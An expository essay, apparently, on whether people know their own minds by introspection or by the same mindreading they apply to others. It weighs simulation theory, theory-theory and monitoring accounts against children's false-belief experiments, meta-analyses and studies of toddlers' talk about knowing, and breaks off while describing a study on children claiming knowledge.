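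Goldman can reduce how much a simulator needs to know. A child can imagine standing outside the room and seeing only the crayon box's label, then let her own mind form the belief, without knowing a rule about people who haven't looked inside. This works less well when she tries to explain an action, because she may not know what situation to imagine. Even so, Carruthers goes too far in saying that no difference between their views would remain. A person could use theory to choose the inputs and still identify the result by introspection, whereas Carruthers denies that people can introspect a decision, pretend or real.

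Carruthers also argues that if Goldman is right, there should be creatures that introspect but can't read other minds, and people who have lost the ability to read others but can still introspect. He says researchers have found neither. He adds that people sometimes sincerely give false explanations of their own behavior. Goldman explains these mistakes by proposing that people sometimes introspect and sometimes interpret themselves. This is reasonable, but unless he says when people use each method, his theory can accommodate almost any mixture of accuracy and error.

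### The threat of collapse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that simulation was really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

Goldman and the philosopher Jane Heal, another founder of simulation theory, replied that people resemble one another far more than they resemble bridges. A person can therefore go through someone else's reasoning without describing it. The method can work because people are alike, even if she has no belief about whether they are. This answers a critic who might say that she must at least assume the resemblance, and that this assumption is a small theory.

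In *Simulation à la Goldman* (2009), Josef Perner and Johannes Brandl argue that Goldman's pretend states bring the threat back. They distinguish using a theory to represent mental states and their connections from replicating a sequence of states. Someone who replicates another's thoughts has to quarantine them from her own. They say Goldman bypasses this problem by giving pretend states a special role.

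The more a pretend belief differs from a real one, the less reason we have to expect the decision process to treat them alike. This could be a problem for simulation theory, because if the mind needs information about which real belief each pretend one stands for, and what that belief would lead to, it is using something like a theory.

Goldman can reply that a pretend belief must affect action differently from a real one but can still lead to the same conclusions. Someone who imagines that Rome is in France can infer, within the imagined situation, that people in Rome speak French. She draws on her ordinary knowledge of France and needs no theory of how beliefs work.

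Desires are more difficult for Goldman's theory. Tooming (2015), in *Without pretense*, doubts that pretend desires differ in kind from real ones, and that pretend beliefs are needed to explain the experiments. Tooming concludes that this part of the theory may be incoherent, though Goldman has another model of mindreading in which simulation plays a much smaller role. If Frank's sister really wants a beer for a moment, Goldman has misdescribed the first step of simulation. But she would still have a decision to recognize at the end, so this objection weakens his claim about introspection less.

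### Simulation without introspection

Robert Gordon thinks people can simulate others without thinking about themselves. On Goldman's account, Frank's sister finds out what she would decide in Frank's situation and attributes that decision to him. Gordon says she can instead imagine being Frank, as an actor becomes a character. Within the pretense, "I" refers to Frank, so she doesn't have to infer anything about him from facts about herself.

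A person can say what someone else believes by using a method that the philosopher Gareth Evans described. If someone asks a man whether he believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, he considers whether it is. If he concludes that it is, he can say that he believes it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because the man moves up from a statement about two cities to a statement about his belief. Carruthers also thinks that people begin by considering the world, but that they must then interpret their answer before they know what they believe.

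Gordon applies the routine inside a simulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching TV. Someone pretending to be Tom asks herself whether Fido enjoys watching TV and answers yes. She can then report that Tom believes Fido enjoys watching TV. Goldman would say she first had to introspect her imagined belief, whereas Gordon thinks she only had to consider the world as Tom sees it.

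Heal argued, as Perner (1994) reports, that a simulator needs some kind of introspective access when the pretense ends and she has to answer a question about the other person. While pretending to be Tom, the simulator says "I believe that Fido enjoys TV." Afterward she must understand that "Tom believes it" reports the same fact. Gordon can say that she marks the statement as Tom's. She can use the mark to identify whose view it was, but not whether Tom believed it, hoped it or feared it.

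Goldman presses this point with the example of a woman asked whether she hopes her team won yesterday. Considering whether the team won doesn't help her answer, since that would tell her at most whether she believes they won. Nichols and Stich add questions such as "What are you thinking about?", which can't be turned into questions about the world because they don't mention a topic.

The same problem arises in understanding other people. In Michael's example, Sammy says "The Yankees will win" and Gertrude realizes that he is in despair, so she expects him to refuse a glass of champagne and to be delighted if the Yankees lose. If he had spoken in hope, she would have expected the opposite. The sentence about the Yankees is the same in both cases, so she can't tell hope from despair by repeating it from Sammy's point of view. Goldman argues that Gordon doesn't explain how people tell the two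 apart.

### The expressivist reply

Gordon answers that people express their attitudes before they describe them. A small child says "I want this one" to get it, much as she might reach for it. She isn't reporting on her mind, but she generally says it when she wants the thing, so her words would be true if taken as a report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon thinks that language leads children in this way from expressing attitudes to attributing them reliably. Someone who simulates another person can express that person's hopes in the same way.

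Michael develops this reply with an idea from Wittgenstein. When a man shouts "That hurts!", the pain makes him shout, as it might make him grimace. He doesn't first observe the pain and then describe it. Michael thinks Goldman may be right that certainty, positive or negative feeling, and bodily states distinguish one attitude from another. But these could affect what people say even if people don't detect them.

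Michael supports this with experiments in which people made choices and then bet on whether they were right. In one, they picked cards from several packs, some better than others. They did better than chance, but they said they were guessing and didn't bet more when they had chosen correctly. In another version, they first rated each pack from −10 to +10 and said which they would pick if they could have only one. Their bets then matched their performance much better. He concludes that they became aware of their feelings about the packs by predicting their own choices, without looking inward.

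The ratings may instead have prompted people to introspect feelings they had been ignoring. If Michael's interpretation is correct, it fits Carruthers's view equally well, because people who learn what they feel by considering what they would choose are interpreting themselves.

The reply shows that a person can say "I hope so" truthfully without first judging that she is in a state of hope. But something must make her say "hope" when she hopes and "fear" when she fears. If a process in her brain responds to this difference and produces the right word, Goldman can call that process introspection. Michael accepts that it may be introspection of a sort, though nothing like perception. They then disagree about whether she has to become aware of the attitude before she can speak, which is a much smaller issue than whether she has any special access to it.

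### A separate mechanism for oneself

Nichols and Stich accept that people have direct access to their own attitudes but deny that they need it to read other people's minds. They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. For example, a woman detects that she wants ice cream, and she reasons about that desire when she works out what it will lead her to do. They think she detects her own states with a special monitoring mechanism but reasons about them with the theory of mind she also uses for other people.

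Nichols and Stich propose a mechanism that copies a stored belief into the frame "I believe that ...". They describe the mind as if it kept beliefs in one box and desires in another. A similar process takes "I eat ice cream" from the desire box and produces the belief "I want to eat ice cream". They suggest that the mechanism is innate and starts working long before a child has a full theory of mind. They suspect that people need a more complicated mechanism to monitor their own perceptions.

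Nichols and Stich cite, as evidence for direct access, studies in which people reported their thoughts while solving problems. In one, participants saw pairs of letters, such as R and P, and said whether they were in alphabetical order. Afterward they reported going through strings of letters in their heads. The more letters they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. The participants had done almost nothing that anyone could see, so Nichols and Stich find it absurd to suppose that these people inferred their thoughts from their own behavior.

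This is a good argument against a theory that allows people only the evidence an observer would have. It is weaker against Carruthers, because a person who silently recites "L, M, N, O, P" produces the sort of inner speech he thinks people can interpret.

The mechanism is also less simple than the boxes make it look. Nichols and Stich say that a box stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects, not a place in the brain. A mechanism that copies only beliefs therefore needs some way to pick them out, which is close to the problem Goldman tried to solve with neural properties. An engineer could solve it by storing beliefs and desires in separate files, but nobody knows whether the brain does anything similar.

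Nichols and Stich can explain why people make mistakes about the causes of their behavior, since finding a cause takes reasoning and a person's theory of mind may be wrong. They also allow the theory of mind to produce beliefs of the form "I believe that p", which may contradict those the monitoring mechanism produces. They leave it to future research to discover which belief a person ends up with in such cases. Until this is known, they can attribute almost any mistake about one's own beliefs to the theory of mind, so their account is hard to refute with such mistakes alone.

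Nichols and Stich's account makes a clearer prediction about damage. A person could lose the ability to detect her own mental states and still read other people's, which should be difficult on Goldman's account. Nichols and Stich suggest this happens in some people with schizophrenia who feel that an outside force controls their actions. Such patients answered questions about other people's minds quite well. But a person can feel that her hand moves by itself and still know what she believes, so these cases don't clearly show a general loss of self-detection.

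### One faculty with two sources of information

A single faculty might instead handle all thoughts about attitudes but have direct information about the person's own. Nichols and Stich discuss this possibility as a version of theory-theory and ask what the theory would be for. If the faculty can already read the contents of the belief box, a simple copying mechanism could produce beliefs about one's own beliefs.

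One answer is that someone who attributes a belief needs to understand what a belief is. Nichols and Stich allow that a young child's "I believe that p" may not be about belief until her theory of mind lets her draw conclusions from it. If so, the monitoring mechanism gives her access to the state, but she needs the theory to think of it as a belief. A single faculty could provide both the access and the theory.

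Leslie's account of how people attribute beliefs to others also gives this view some support. If the mindreading faculty treats a stranger's beliefs as true by default, it has to draw on its owner's beliefs to work out what the stranger believes. It would be odd if it could use those beliefs to describe a stranger but not its owner. Carruthers can reply that the faculty receives only an answer to a question about the world, such as "the shop is closed", and not the information that its owner believes this. But to attribute the belief to its owner, the faculty would need little more than a rule for adding "I believe that" to the answer.

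### What each position predicts

The predictions below concern attitudes such as beliefs and decisions, because even Carruthers accepts that people have direct access to sights and feelings. The predictions about autism assume that it mainly impairs the ability to read other people. In a dual-task experiment, people make judgments while doing a second task. If both tasks need the same mental resources, people should do worse on at least one.

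Carruthers's account and the view with two sources of information both involve a single faculty, so experiments that compare judgments about oneself with judgments about others will often fail to distinguish the two theories. Cases with little sensory evidence to interpret are a better test.

| Evidence | Goldman and Harris | Gordon | Monitoring mechanism | One faculty, two sources | Mindreading is prior |
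|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's order of success | Own current attitudes first; little or no lead on the self question, which concerns a past belief | No lead for the self in real attributions, though "I want" may come early as an expression | Own current attitudes early; self and other need not improve together | Largely together, with a lead for the self where introspection helps | Largely together, with a lead for the self where the child has more evidence; hard to tell from two sources |
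| Adults' errors | Egocentric errors about others; errors about oneself when people interpret instead of introspecting | Same as Goldman about others; unclear about one's own hopes and intentions | Errors about why one acted; fewer about what one currently believes or wants | Errors about oneself mainly where introspection gives no answer | Errors even about current beliefs and decisions when sensory evidence misleads |
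| Autism | Knowledge of one's own current attitudes can survive | Same as Goldman for simple reports of belief | Same as Goldman for detecting attitudes; reasoning about one's own mind suffers | Judgments about self and others both suffer | Same as two sources |
| Dual tasks | A task that burdens imagination harms judgments about others more than about oneself | Same as Goldman | A task that occupies mindreading leaves detection of one's own attitudes intact | A task that occupies the faculty harms judgments about both | Same as two sources |
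| Creatures that monitor themselves but do not read minds | Expected at some stage of evolution | Possible if the monitoring needs no mental concepts | Possible, including creatures that detect their own attitudes | Possible if the faculty first served the self | Possible only for simpler signals, such as uncertainty or effort; no thoughts about their own attitudes |

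## Experiments on children's own and others' false beliefs

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When an experimenter asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate, four- and five-year-olds often say the cupboard, but three-year-olds typically say the drawer.

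In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) investigated why three-year-olds struggle to attribute false beliefs. They suspected that the children lack a necessary concept, but the children might instead have forgotten essential facts, not known what people normally expect, or misunderstood the question. A candy tube with something else inside helps address the second of these alternatives because it fools the child first, so she can hardly be unaware of what people expect to find in it. The experimenter can also ask the child about her own mistake. Sobel notes that the children did better on this question than on the one about another person.

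A year later, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington found the opposite. They showed children a candy box with pencils in it, then asked what a child called Nicky would think was inside and what they themselves had thought before the experimenter opened it. The question about Nicky was easier. Children who got one question right also tended to get the other right.

Wimmer and Hartl (1991), in *Against the Cartesian view of mind*, found that between the ages of three and five, children became much better at identifying their own earlier belief as false, explaining what had caused that belief, and inferring what another person would believe after seeing something misleading.

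According to *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999), about 70 percent of three-year-olds name the real contents when asked what they had thought was in the tube, although they believed something else less than ten seconds earlier. They even have trouble recalling what they said was in it. For other people's beliefs, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined results from many laboratories and estimated that children are right half the time at 44 months. They do worse than chance up to about 41 months, so they can't simply be guessing, and better than chance from about 48 months.

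### The argument from parallel errors

Gopnik argues from results like these that children apply a single theory of mind to themselves and to others. The argument also requires that a child with direct access to her own beliefs could easily report one she held a minute ago, and that children's errors about themselves match their errors about other people, with both kinds of answer improving at about age four.

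Her critics mostly accept that three-year-olds make the errors, but they deny that a recent belief would be so easy to report. Some also doubt that children's errors about their own false beliefs match their errors about other people's.

### How easy should a minute-old belief be to report?

A child might know directly that she believes there are crayons in the box and still be unable to report this after she has seen the candles inside, just as someone can see a clock clearly and be unable to say ten minutes later what time it showed. To report her earlier belief, the child would have to store something about it while she held it, then retrieve it after learning that it was wrong.

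A commentary published with *How we know our minds* describes all introspection as retrospection, because people always report on a moment that has just passed. On this view, some reports depend on reasoning as well as memory. A person may conclude that she must have thought one thing even though she remembers thinking another. A three-year-old would be doing the same if she reasoned that she must have thought the box had candles in it because it does.

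Gopnik replied that about a dozen of the commentaries offered explanations of this general kind, all different, so her theory had no obvious alternative. This is a weak defense, because several of the proposed difficulties could affect the same child, and disagreement about which matters most does not show that none of them matters.

Hindsight bias is one of the better candidates. People who have learned how something turned out tend to overestimate how much they knew beforehand. Sobel describes a 2007 study by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, who measured this bias in preschoolers and also gave them several sets of false-belief tasks. Children with more hindsight bias did worse on the sets that included questions about their own beliefs, but the researchers found no significant relation for the set that asked only about other people. This suggests that a child's current knowledge distorts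 her memory of what she thought, and that the self question measures this distortion as well as her understanding of belief.

Wimmer and Hartl tried to rule out poor memory as the reason children fail the usual task. In one version, the tube really did contain Smarties at first. The experimenter swapped them for something else in front of the child, then asked what the child had thought was inside. Three-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly than in the usual task. Wimmer and Hartl concluded that neither poor memory nor misunderstanding the question explained those failures.

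The swap shows that three-year-olds can answer a question about the past without confusing it with a question about the present. But a child who answers "Smarties" may only be remembering what was in the tube. Her belief was also never corrected, so the result leaves open whether being corrected makes an old belief harder to retrieve.

### Memory for pretending, imagining and wanting

Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter gave a stronger reply to the memory objection in 1991 by asking three-year-olds about other mental states that had just changed. In one test, which Nichols and Stich describe, a child pretended that an empty glass held orange juice. The experimenter turned the glass over and asked her to pretend that it held hot chocolate, then asked what she had pretended the first time. Nearly all the children answered correctly. In another test, children closed their eyes and thought of a blue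 dog and then of a red balloon. More than 80 percent could say which they had thought of first.

Gopnik's explanation is that three-year-olds already understand pretending and imagining but not false belief. If they could not remember their earlier mental states at all, they should have failed these tests too. A new state also doesn't always drive out the old one, since the children still remembered the orange juice after the hot chocolate had replaced it.

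In the pretense and imagination tests, however, the experimenter told the children what to pretend or imagine, so they could answer by remembering her instructions. Nothing that happened later showed that their pretense about orange juice was mistaken. Beliefs, unlike pretenses, are supposed to match reality, so a child who finds candles in a crayon box has a reason to discard her belief that it holds crayons. Hindsight bias could therefore distort her memory of the belief without affecting her memory of the pretense.

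Gopnik and Slaughter's results for hunger are harder to explain in this way. They asked children before a snack whether they were hungry, let them eat as much as they wanted, and then asked whether they had been hungry earlier. Between 30 and 40 percent of the three-year-olds wrongly said that they had felt the same before the snack as they did now. Eating does not show that the earlier hunger was mistaken, yet many children misreported it. Gopnik would say that children understand desires later than pretense but earlier than false beliefs. Perhaps full children just find it hard to remember being hungry, as many adults do when they shop for food after lunch.

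Three-year-olds often misremember even what they said, which creates a different problem for Gopnik. A child's statement that there are Smarties in the tube is a public event, so she doesn't need a theory of belief to recall it. If she misremembers her statement as well as her belief, at least part of her difficulty seems to lie in recalling the moment before the experimenter opened the tube.

### Helping children remember

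Barreau and Morton tried to make the child's earlier belief easier to recall. After a child had said what she thought was in the tube, the experimenter moved the contents into a bag without showing them to her, and she said what she thought was in the bag. The experimenter then revealed the contents. Children recalled their belief about the tube better than their belief about the bag, which had just been shown to be false.

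Both beliefs were equally mistaken, so a child with no concept of false belief should have found them equally hard to report. Gopnik could answer that some children may not have realized that both were mistaken. A child who saw pencils come out of the bag might still think the tube had held Smarties, and say "Smarties" for that reason. The experiment favors the memory explanation only if the children understood that the same objects had been in the tube all along.

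Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée published an experiment in 1991 in which children made a record of their belief about what was in a Smarties tube. After saying that it contained Smarties, each child chose a picture of Smarties and posted it in a box, where she could no longer see it. The experimenter then showed her the real contents and asked what she had thought was inside when she posted the picture. Children who had posted a picture of Smarties were more likely to answer "Smarties" than children who had taken the usual test. Posting an unrelated picture did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from having a memorable event to mark the time.

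One interpretation is that young children can recognize their own false beliefs but focus too strongly on present reality, and the picture helps by giving them a physical reminder of what they believed. Alternatively, the child may just be reporting which picture she posted. The experiment can't fully distinguish these explanations because the picture and the belief had the same content. It does show that failures in the ordinary task depend on more than whether a child has the concept of belief.

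Nichols and Stich rely most on an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie, who helped children remember what had happened and compared them with children judging someone else. A child hid a biscuit. While she was behind a screen, someone moved the biscuit, and she then searched in the wrong place. The experimenter played her a video of all this, paused it at the search, and asked why she was looking there and where she had thought the biscuit was. Other children went through the same events but saw a video of a different child making the same mistake, supposedly because the experimenter had rewound the tape too far.

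Children who watched themselves were much more likely to mention a false belief. According to Nichols and Stich, such a reminder helps children judge their own past beliefs but makes little difference to their judgments about others. Gopnik's theory does not predict this difference, because a child whose theory of mind does not include false beliefs should misread both videos in the same way.

Nichols and Stich explain the result with the separate monitoring mechanism they propose. When the child first sees the box, the mechanism produces the thought that she believes there is candy in it, and this leaves a memory. Later her theory of mind, which at three tends to treat everyone's beliefs as true, produces the conflicting thought that she had believed there were pencils in it. She normally answers from her theory because the memory is weak. The video strengthens the memory, so she answers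 from it more often.

Their explanation fits the data, but the results can also be explained without a special mechanism. A child who watches herself walk to the wrong place may remember picturing the biscuit there, or saying to herself that it was there. On Carruthers's account, children can interpret such memories. A video of another child can't revive a memory like this, because the viewer never had one. The result is therefore a problem for the view that children judge themselves and others on the same evidence, but less of one for the view that they interpret themselves with extra evidence. Video also helped less in some later experiments, where replaying the first part of the test produced an improvement too small to be statistically significant.

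These experiments undermine the assumption that if children had direct access to their own beliefs, they could easily report one they held a minute earlier. A three-year-old can answer wrongly because she has trouble retrieving the earlier belief or because what she now knows interferes, and small changes to the task that ease these difficulties often improve her answer. The experiments do not establish that she had direct access to the belief in the first place.

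### Do children's errors match?

Gopnik's argument also needs children to be about equally good at judging themselves and others across a range of mental states. She and Andrew Meltzoff set out the evidence in 1994. They claimed that before the age of three, children understand pretense, imagination and simple facts about what someone can see, both in themselves and in others. They thought children come to understand desires between three and four, and false beliefs and the sources of beliefs after four.

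Nichols and Stich respond to each item on this list. They accept that children recognize simple perceptions early in both themselves and others, but they think their own theory can explain this just as well. They also accept that three-year-olds have trouble saying how they or someone else came to know what was in a drawer. A child may say that she saw an object when someone told her about it. They answer that working out where a belief came from requires reasoning, for which they too posit a single theory of mind.

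Nichols and Stich argue that, for desires, Gopnik and Meltzoff compared two tests with little in common. In the test about the self, children were asked whether they had been hungry before a snack. In the test about other people, a woman called Ellie tasted a cookie and made a disgusted face, and children said whether she thought it was yummy. The children were judging Ellie's opinion of the cookie, which she had shown on her face. For a proper comparison, Nichols and Stich suggest that a child who has just had a snack could watch another child who is about to start his, and say whether he is hungry.

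Some theorists think pretense counts against a parallel between children's understanding of their own minds and their understanding of others'. In a 1997 experiment, Rosen and colleagues showed children a television program in which the characters sat on a bench and pretended to be on an airplane. The experimenters asked whether the characters were thinking about being on an airplane or about sitting on a bench, and 90 percent of three-year-olds chose the bench. Children of the same age had almost no trouble saying that they themselves had pretended a glass held orange juice.

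Nichols and Stich admit that the two tests do not match exactly. An adult had told the children with the glass what to pretend, while those watching television had to work out the pretence themselves. "Thinking about" is also vaguer than "pretending", so a child could reasonably suppose that people sitting on a bench are thinking about the bench. They also cite tests of seeing and of knowledge and ignorance in which three-year-olds judge themselves better than they judge others.

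Even with these doubts, the match is much less extensive than Gopnik and Meltzoff claimed. This counts against Gopnik's theory but does little to confirm Nichols and Stich's, which could have accommodated a close match nearly as easily.

Wellman and colleagues cite records of everyday talk in which children contrast a belief with reality, as in "I thought this was a crocodile, but it's an alligator." Children begin to say such things between the ages of three and four, when many still fail the laboratory tests. The child in this example has noticed her own error and is correcting it as she speaks, so she does not have to recover the belief in response to a question.

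### The 2001 meta-analysis

By the end of the 1990s, so many laboratories had run false-belief tests that their results were hard to summarize. Wellman and colleagues collected 178 studies, with 591 separate conditions, and treated each condition as one data point. The questions about children's own beliefs all concerned a container or an object with a misleading appearance, so the researchers left out stories like Maxi's to make a fair comparison. This left 117 conditions that asked about the child's own belief and 118 similar ones that asked about another person's.

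Wellman and colleagues found no reliable difference between children's success on questions about their own false beliefs and those about others'. The probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance was 0.18, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Success rates on the two questions were almost identical among the youngest children and rose together with age. Wellman and colleagues also tested whether the gap changed with age. The probability for that test was 0.07, just above the cutoff, and they treated it as another null result.

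They used these findings to argue against simulation theory. If children understand others by drawing on their own experience, they argued, children should understand themselves first. They added that simulation theory seems to have trouble explaining why children make systematic mistakes about their own false beliefs at all. However, they acknowledged Harris's reply that the question about the child's own belief requires remembering a past belief and setting aside a present one. They called their own evidence important but not definitive.

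Harris's reply is a good one, since neither his account nor Goldman's clearly predicts that children will do better on the self question. Another part of the meta-analysis supports the idea that children's current knowledge interferes with their answers. In some of the tests about other people, the real object was gone when the experimenter asked the question, for instance because someone had eaten Maxi's chocolate. Wellman and colleagues estimate that 44-month-olds, who are right half the time when the object is present, would be right 68 percent of the time when it is gone.

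But the same analysis limits how much interference can explain. Making the real object disappear, stating or picturing the false belief, and presenting the switch as a trick each helped children about equally at every age. The analysis estimates that even all these aids together would not have brought the youngest children reliably above chance, and it concludes that children's understanding of belief really changes during these years. This is still compatible with direct access to one's own beliefs.

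### Sobel's crossover

Sobel returned to the result that had narrowly missed significance. He searched for studies of the unexpected contents task and read 756 articles and datasets. He kept those that gave separate results for the self or other question among typically developing children with an average age between three and five, which left 91 papers or datasets with 244 conditions. He left out his own laboratory's work to analyze it separately.

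Younger children did better on questions about their own false beliefs than on questions about other people's. The gap closed with age, and the oldest children studied did better on questions about other people's beliefs. The effect was small. Allowing the gap to change with age raised the share of variation between conditions that Sobel's model explained from 28 to 29 percent (p = 0.04).

Many of these studies asked only one of the two questions, so differences between the groups of children could explain some of the gap. Sobel therefore repeated the analysis with the 37 papers or datasets in which the same children answered both. The pattern was clearer (p ≈ 0.001), and the published figures show that the two questions were equally difficult at roughly the fourth birthday. These papers were a subset of the original 91, so this was a better-controlled analysis of some of the same evidence,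 not an independent confirmation.

In an independent sample of 1,231 children from Sobel's laboratory, 55 percent correctly answered the question about another person's belief and 52 percent the question about their own. These totals don't show the change with age, because they combine 339 three-year-olds with a much larger group of 892 four-year-olds. The three-year-olds again did relatively better on the question about their own belief, and the four-year-olds on the question about another person's.

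Sobel also reports that children in the published studies did better on the self question overall, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the crossover. When a statistical model lets the gap between two questions vary with age, its separate estimate for question type normally describes the gap at age zero, which is far outside the range of the data. In the laboratory sample, this estimate indicated better performance on the self question, even though more children correctly answered the question about others.

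### Why earlier studies missed it

Sobel drew thousands of smaller random samples from his laboratory's data to see how often an ordinary experiment would detect the crossover. About 11 percent of the simulated experiments with 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds found a statistically significant change in the gap, compared with 44 percent of those with 200 children in each group. By contrast, 83 percent of the smaller experiments showed that older children do better overall. The published studies in which the same children answered both questions had an average sample of about 35.

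Each child's answer is also a noisy measure. Wellman and colleagues found that children gave the same kind of answer on two equivalent false-belief tests in a row 84 percent of the time. That much inconsistency makes a gap of a few percentage points hard to detect. The founding studies by Perner's group and by Gopnik and Astington may therefore have had opposite results by chance, or because of small differences in age and procedure.

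Sobel's laboratory always asked about another person's belief before asking about the child's own, which could have created a false crossover. If children tend to change their answer when an adult asks a second, similar question, then three-year-olds, who usually get the first question wrong, would often switch to the right answer, and four-year-olds would often switch to the wrong one. But children changed their answer about as often when their first answer was right (36 percent) as when it was wrong (34 percent). The crossover also appeared in 37 published conditions that always asked about the child's own belief first. Question order therefore doesn't seem to be the cause.

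Sobel's data also offer some support for Gopnik. Among children of the same age, those who correctly answered the question about their own belief had about 2.7 times the odds of correctly answering the question about another person's. This relation was no longer significant when Sobel let its strength vary with age, which he takes as a further hint that the two abilities develop differently. But the estimate hardly changed, while its margin of error grew more than eightfold, so the relation had become harder to measure and there was no reason to think it had disappeared. Both answers evidently depend on something in common, which could be a theory of belief, imagination, or the ability to ignore what is really in the box.

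### Why neither family of theories predicts the crossover

Gopnik's theory-theory predicts that children will find questions about their own and others' false beliefs about equally difficult at every age. A simple self-first theory predicts that questions about the self will be easier at first, and perhaps that questions about others will later become as easy. Neither this theory nor Goldman's and Harris's accounts predict that questions about others will become the easier ones. Carruthers can attribute an early advantage for the self to better evidence, but he too would need another explanation for why children later lose it.

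Sobel's main suggestion is that the self question tests different things as children develop. He builds on a later proposal by Harris that people have privileged access only to beliefs they still take to be accurate. Once a belief turns out to be wrong, they have to reconstruct it. In Sobel's version, young three-year-olds do not yet realize that seeing the candles should change what they believe about the box, and their own beliefs are more prominent to them than anyone else's. Older children do realize this, so for them the self question becomes a test of memory and is subject to hindsight bias.

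The later half of this explanation has some support. In a 2011 study, Bernstein and colleagues found more hindsight bias in four-year-olds than in three- or five-year-olds, though these differences were at best marginally significant. The earlier half is less convincing, because a three-year-old whose present belief about the candles is especially prominent would be expected to answer "candles", which is wrong. Her small advantage on the self question depends on her retaining some trace of her earlier belief about the crayons, which privileged access to her present beliefs does not provide.

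Sobel also considers whether older children pay more attention to other people's minds. At three, children may be preoccupied with their own growing sense of self. During the following year, they may discover that beliefs are hidden causes of what people do, and they most often need to explain other people's actions. This would make the question about another person's belief easier without making the children's memory worse. Helping four-year-olds remember their own earlier belief, for example with a posted picture, could distinguish the two explanations. If poor memory is the cause, the advantage for the question about another person should shrink.

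Because the effect is so small, Sobel accepts that it may reflect minor differences in the general reasoning the two questions require. He therefore recommends that researchers stop adding the two scores together without justification. He had to exclude 63 papers that reported only a combined score for the self and other questions, and another 110 that mixed this score with results from other false-belief tests.

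### Right answers without false beliefs

All these arguments assume that a child who answers "crayons" has attributed a false belief to someone. Fabricius, Gonzales, Pesch and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Perceptual access reasoning (PAR) in developing a representational theory of mind*, arguing that young children pass false-belief tests by using a simpler rule, that people who can see something know about it and people who can't see it don't. A child using this rule reasons that her father hasn't looked in the box, so he doesn't know what is in it and will get it wrong. She says "crayons" because it is the obvious wrong answer.

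This rule gives the wrong result when someone has a true belief about something he can no longer see. Suppose Maxi puts his chocolate in the cupboard and goes out, and nobody moves it before he comes back. A child who thinks that people know only what they can see will conclude that Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is and will look in the wrong place. Fabricius and colleagues say that children who pass false-belief tests fail true-belief tests of this general kind, and that children do not understand until middle childhood that beliefs last in memory.

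Other psychologists suspect that the true-belief question confuses children because it is so easy that they assume an adult who asks it must have some catch in mind. If they are right, the failures reflect children's understanding of conversation rather than of belief. Bloom and German (2000) criticized psychologists' reliance on false-belief tests and thought their arguments applied equally to the version about the child's own belief.

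If Fabricius and colleagues are right, the improvement at four comes from a rule about seeing and not from a new understanding of belief, so Gopnik's argument no longer explains it. The rule might also help explain Sobel's crossover. A child can easily apply it to her father, who is outside the room and still hasn't seen the candles, but applying it to herself is harder because she has now seen them and has to think back to when she had not. Children who have just learned the rule could then do better on the question about their father, even if they understand his mind no better than their own.

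## Earlier signs in young children, infants and animals

Children talk about what people see and know well before they can answer questions about false beliefs. Questions about seeing and knowing are also a fairer test, because the child reports a current state instead of recalling a belief she has given up. Gonzales, Fabricius and Kupfer (2018), in *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development*, asked 236 children about their own seeing and knowing and about another person's. Two- and three-year-olds correctly reported their own seeing, but children could not report their own knowing until about ten months later. They could correctly attribute each state to someone else about seven months after they could report it in themselves.

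A simple self-first account predicts a lead of this kind. Gopnik, who thinks children apply one theory to everyone, has more trouble explaining it than Carruthers does. Carruthers agrees that people introspect what they see, so he would expect children to report their own seeing early. A child who has looked into a box can also picture the toy inside, which gives her evidence about her own knowledge that she lacks about anyone else's. The ten-month delay also fits his account, because he thinks she can introspect that she sees the toy but has to infer that she knows where it is. Another possible reason for the delay is that "know" is a harder word to learn than "see".

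Around 1990, four teams let either a child or another person look into a box, then asked the child who knew what was inside. Two teams found that three- and four-year-olds judged their own knowledge more accurately than the other person's, and two found no difference. Gonzales (2015), in *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, attributes one of the null results to how answers were scored. Bradford Pillow counted a child as right about herself if, after looking, she said both that she knew and that the other person didn't. This score combined an answer about the child with an answer about the other person, which would hide any advantage children had in judging their own knowledge.

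Gonzales suggests that a shortcut may explain the other null result. In every trial, one person had looked and the other hadn't, so a child who knew her own state could answer correctly about the other person by saying the opposite. A warm-up game about who was holding the green tokens may have taught children this pattern. Gonzales then ran two studies, with 66 and 43 children. In both, three- and four-year-olds found the question about the other person harder than the one about themselves. Five-year-olds in the first study were nearly perfect on both questions.

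Children's everyday speech supports the same conclusion. Harris, Yang and Cui (2017), in *'I Don't Know'*, studied how two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child used the verb "know" up to age three. As Sobel summarizes their results, the children said "I don't know" more often than "You don't know", and asked about other people's knowledge more often than their own.

Three children is a very small sample, and conversation could produce the same pattern. Adults ask small children questions all day, which gives the children many occasions to say "I don't know" and few to say "You don't know." A person also has little reason to ask others what she herself knows.

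Children also signal ignorance without words. In *Young children communicate their ignorance and ask questions*, Harris, Bartz and Rowe report that toddlers who don't know something look toward an adult or shrug. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that recorded 64 American children every four months. By 22 months, a fifth had turned up their palms to show they didn't know something, and by 42 months almost half had. Spoken statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months. But a toddler could turn up her palms because no answer has come to her, without thinking about her own mind. Gordon similarly thinks "I want this one" begins as a way of getting something.

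### Claiming to know

Young children are much worse at recognizing their own ignorance when they have some information. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, hid a toy in a box and asked 92 Austrian children whether they knew which toy it was. In one condition, the children had seen no toys. In another, they had seen two toys and knew the experimenter had put one of them in the box behind a screen. In a third, they had looked inside the box.

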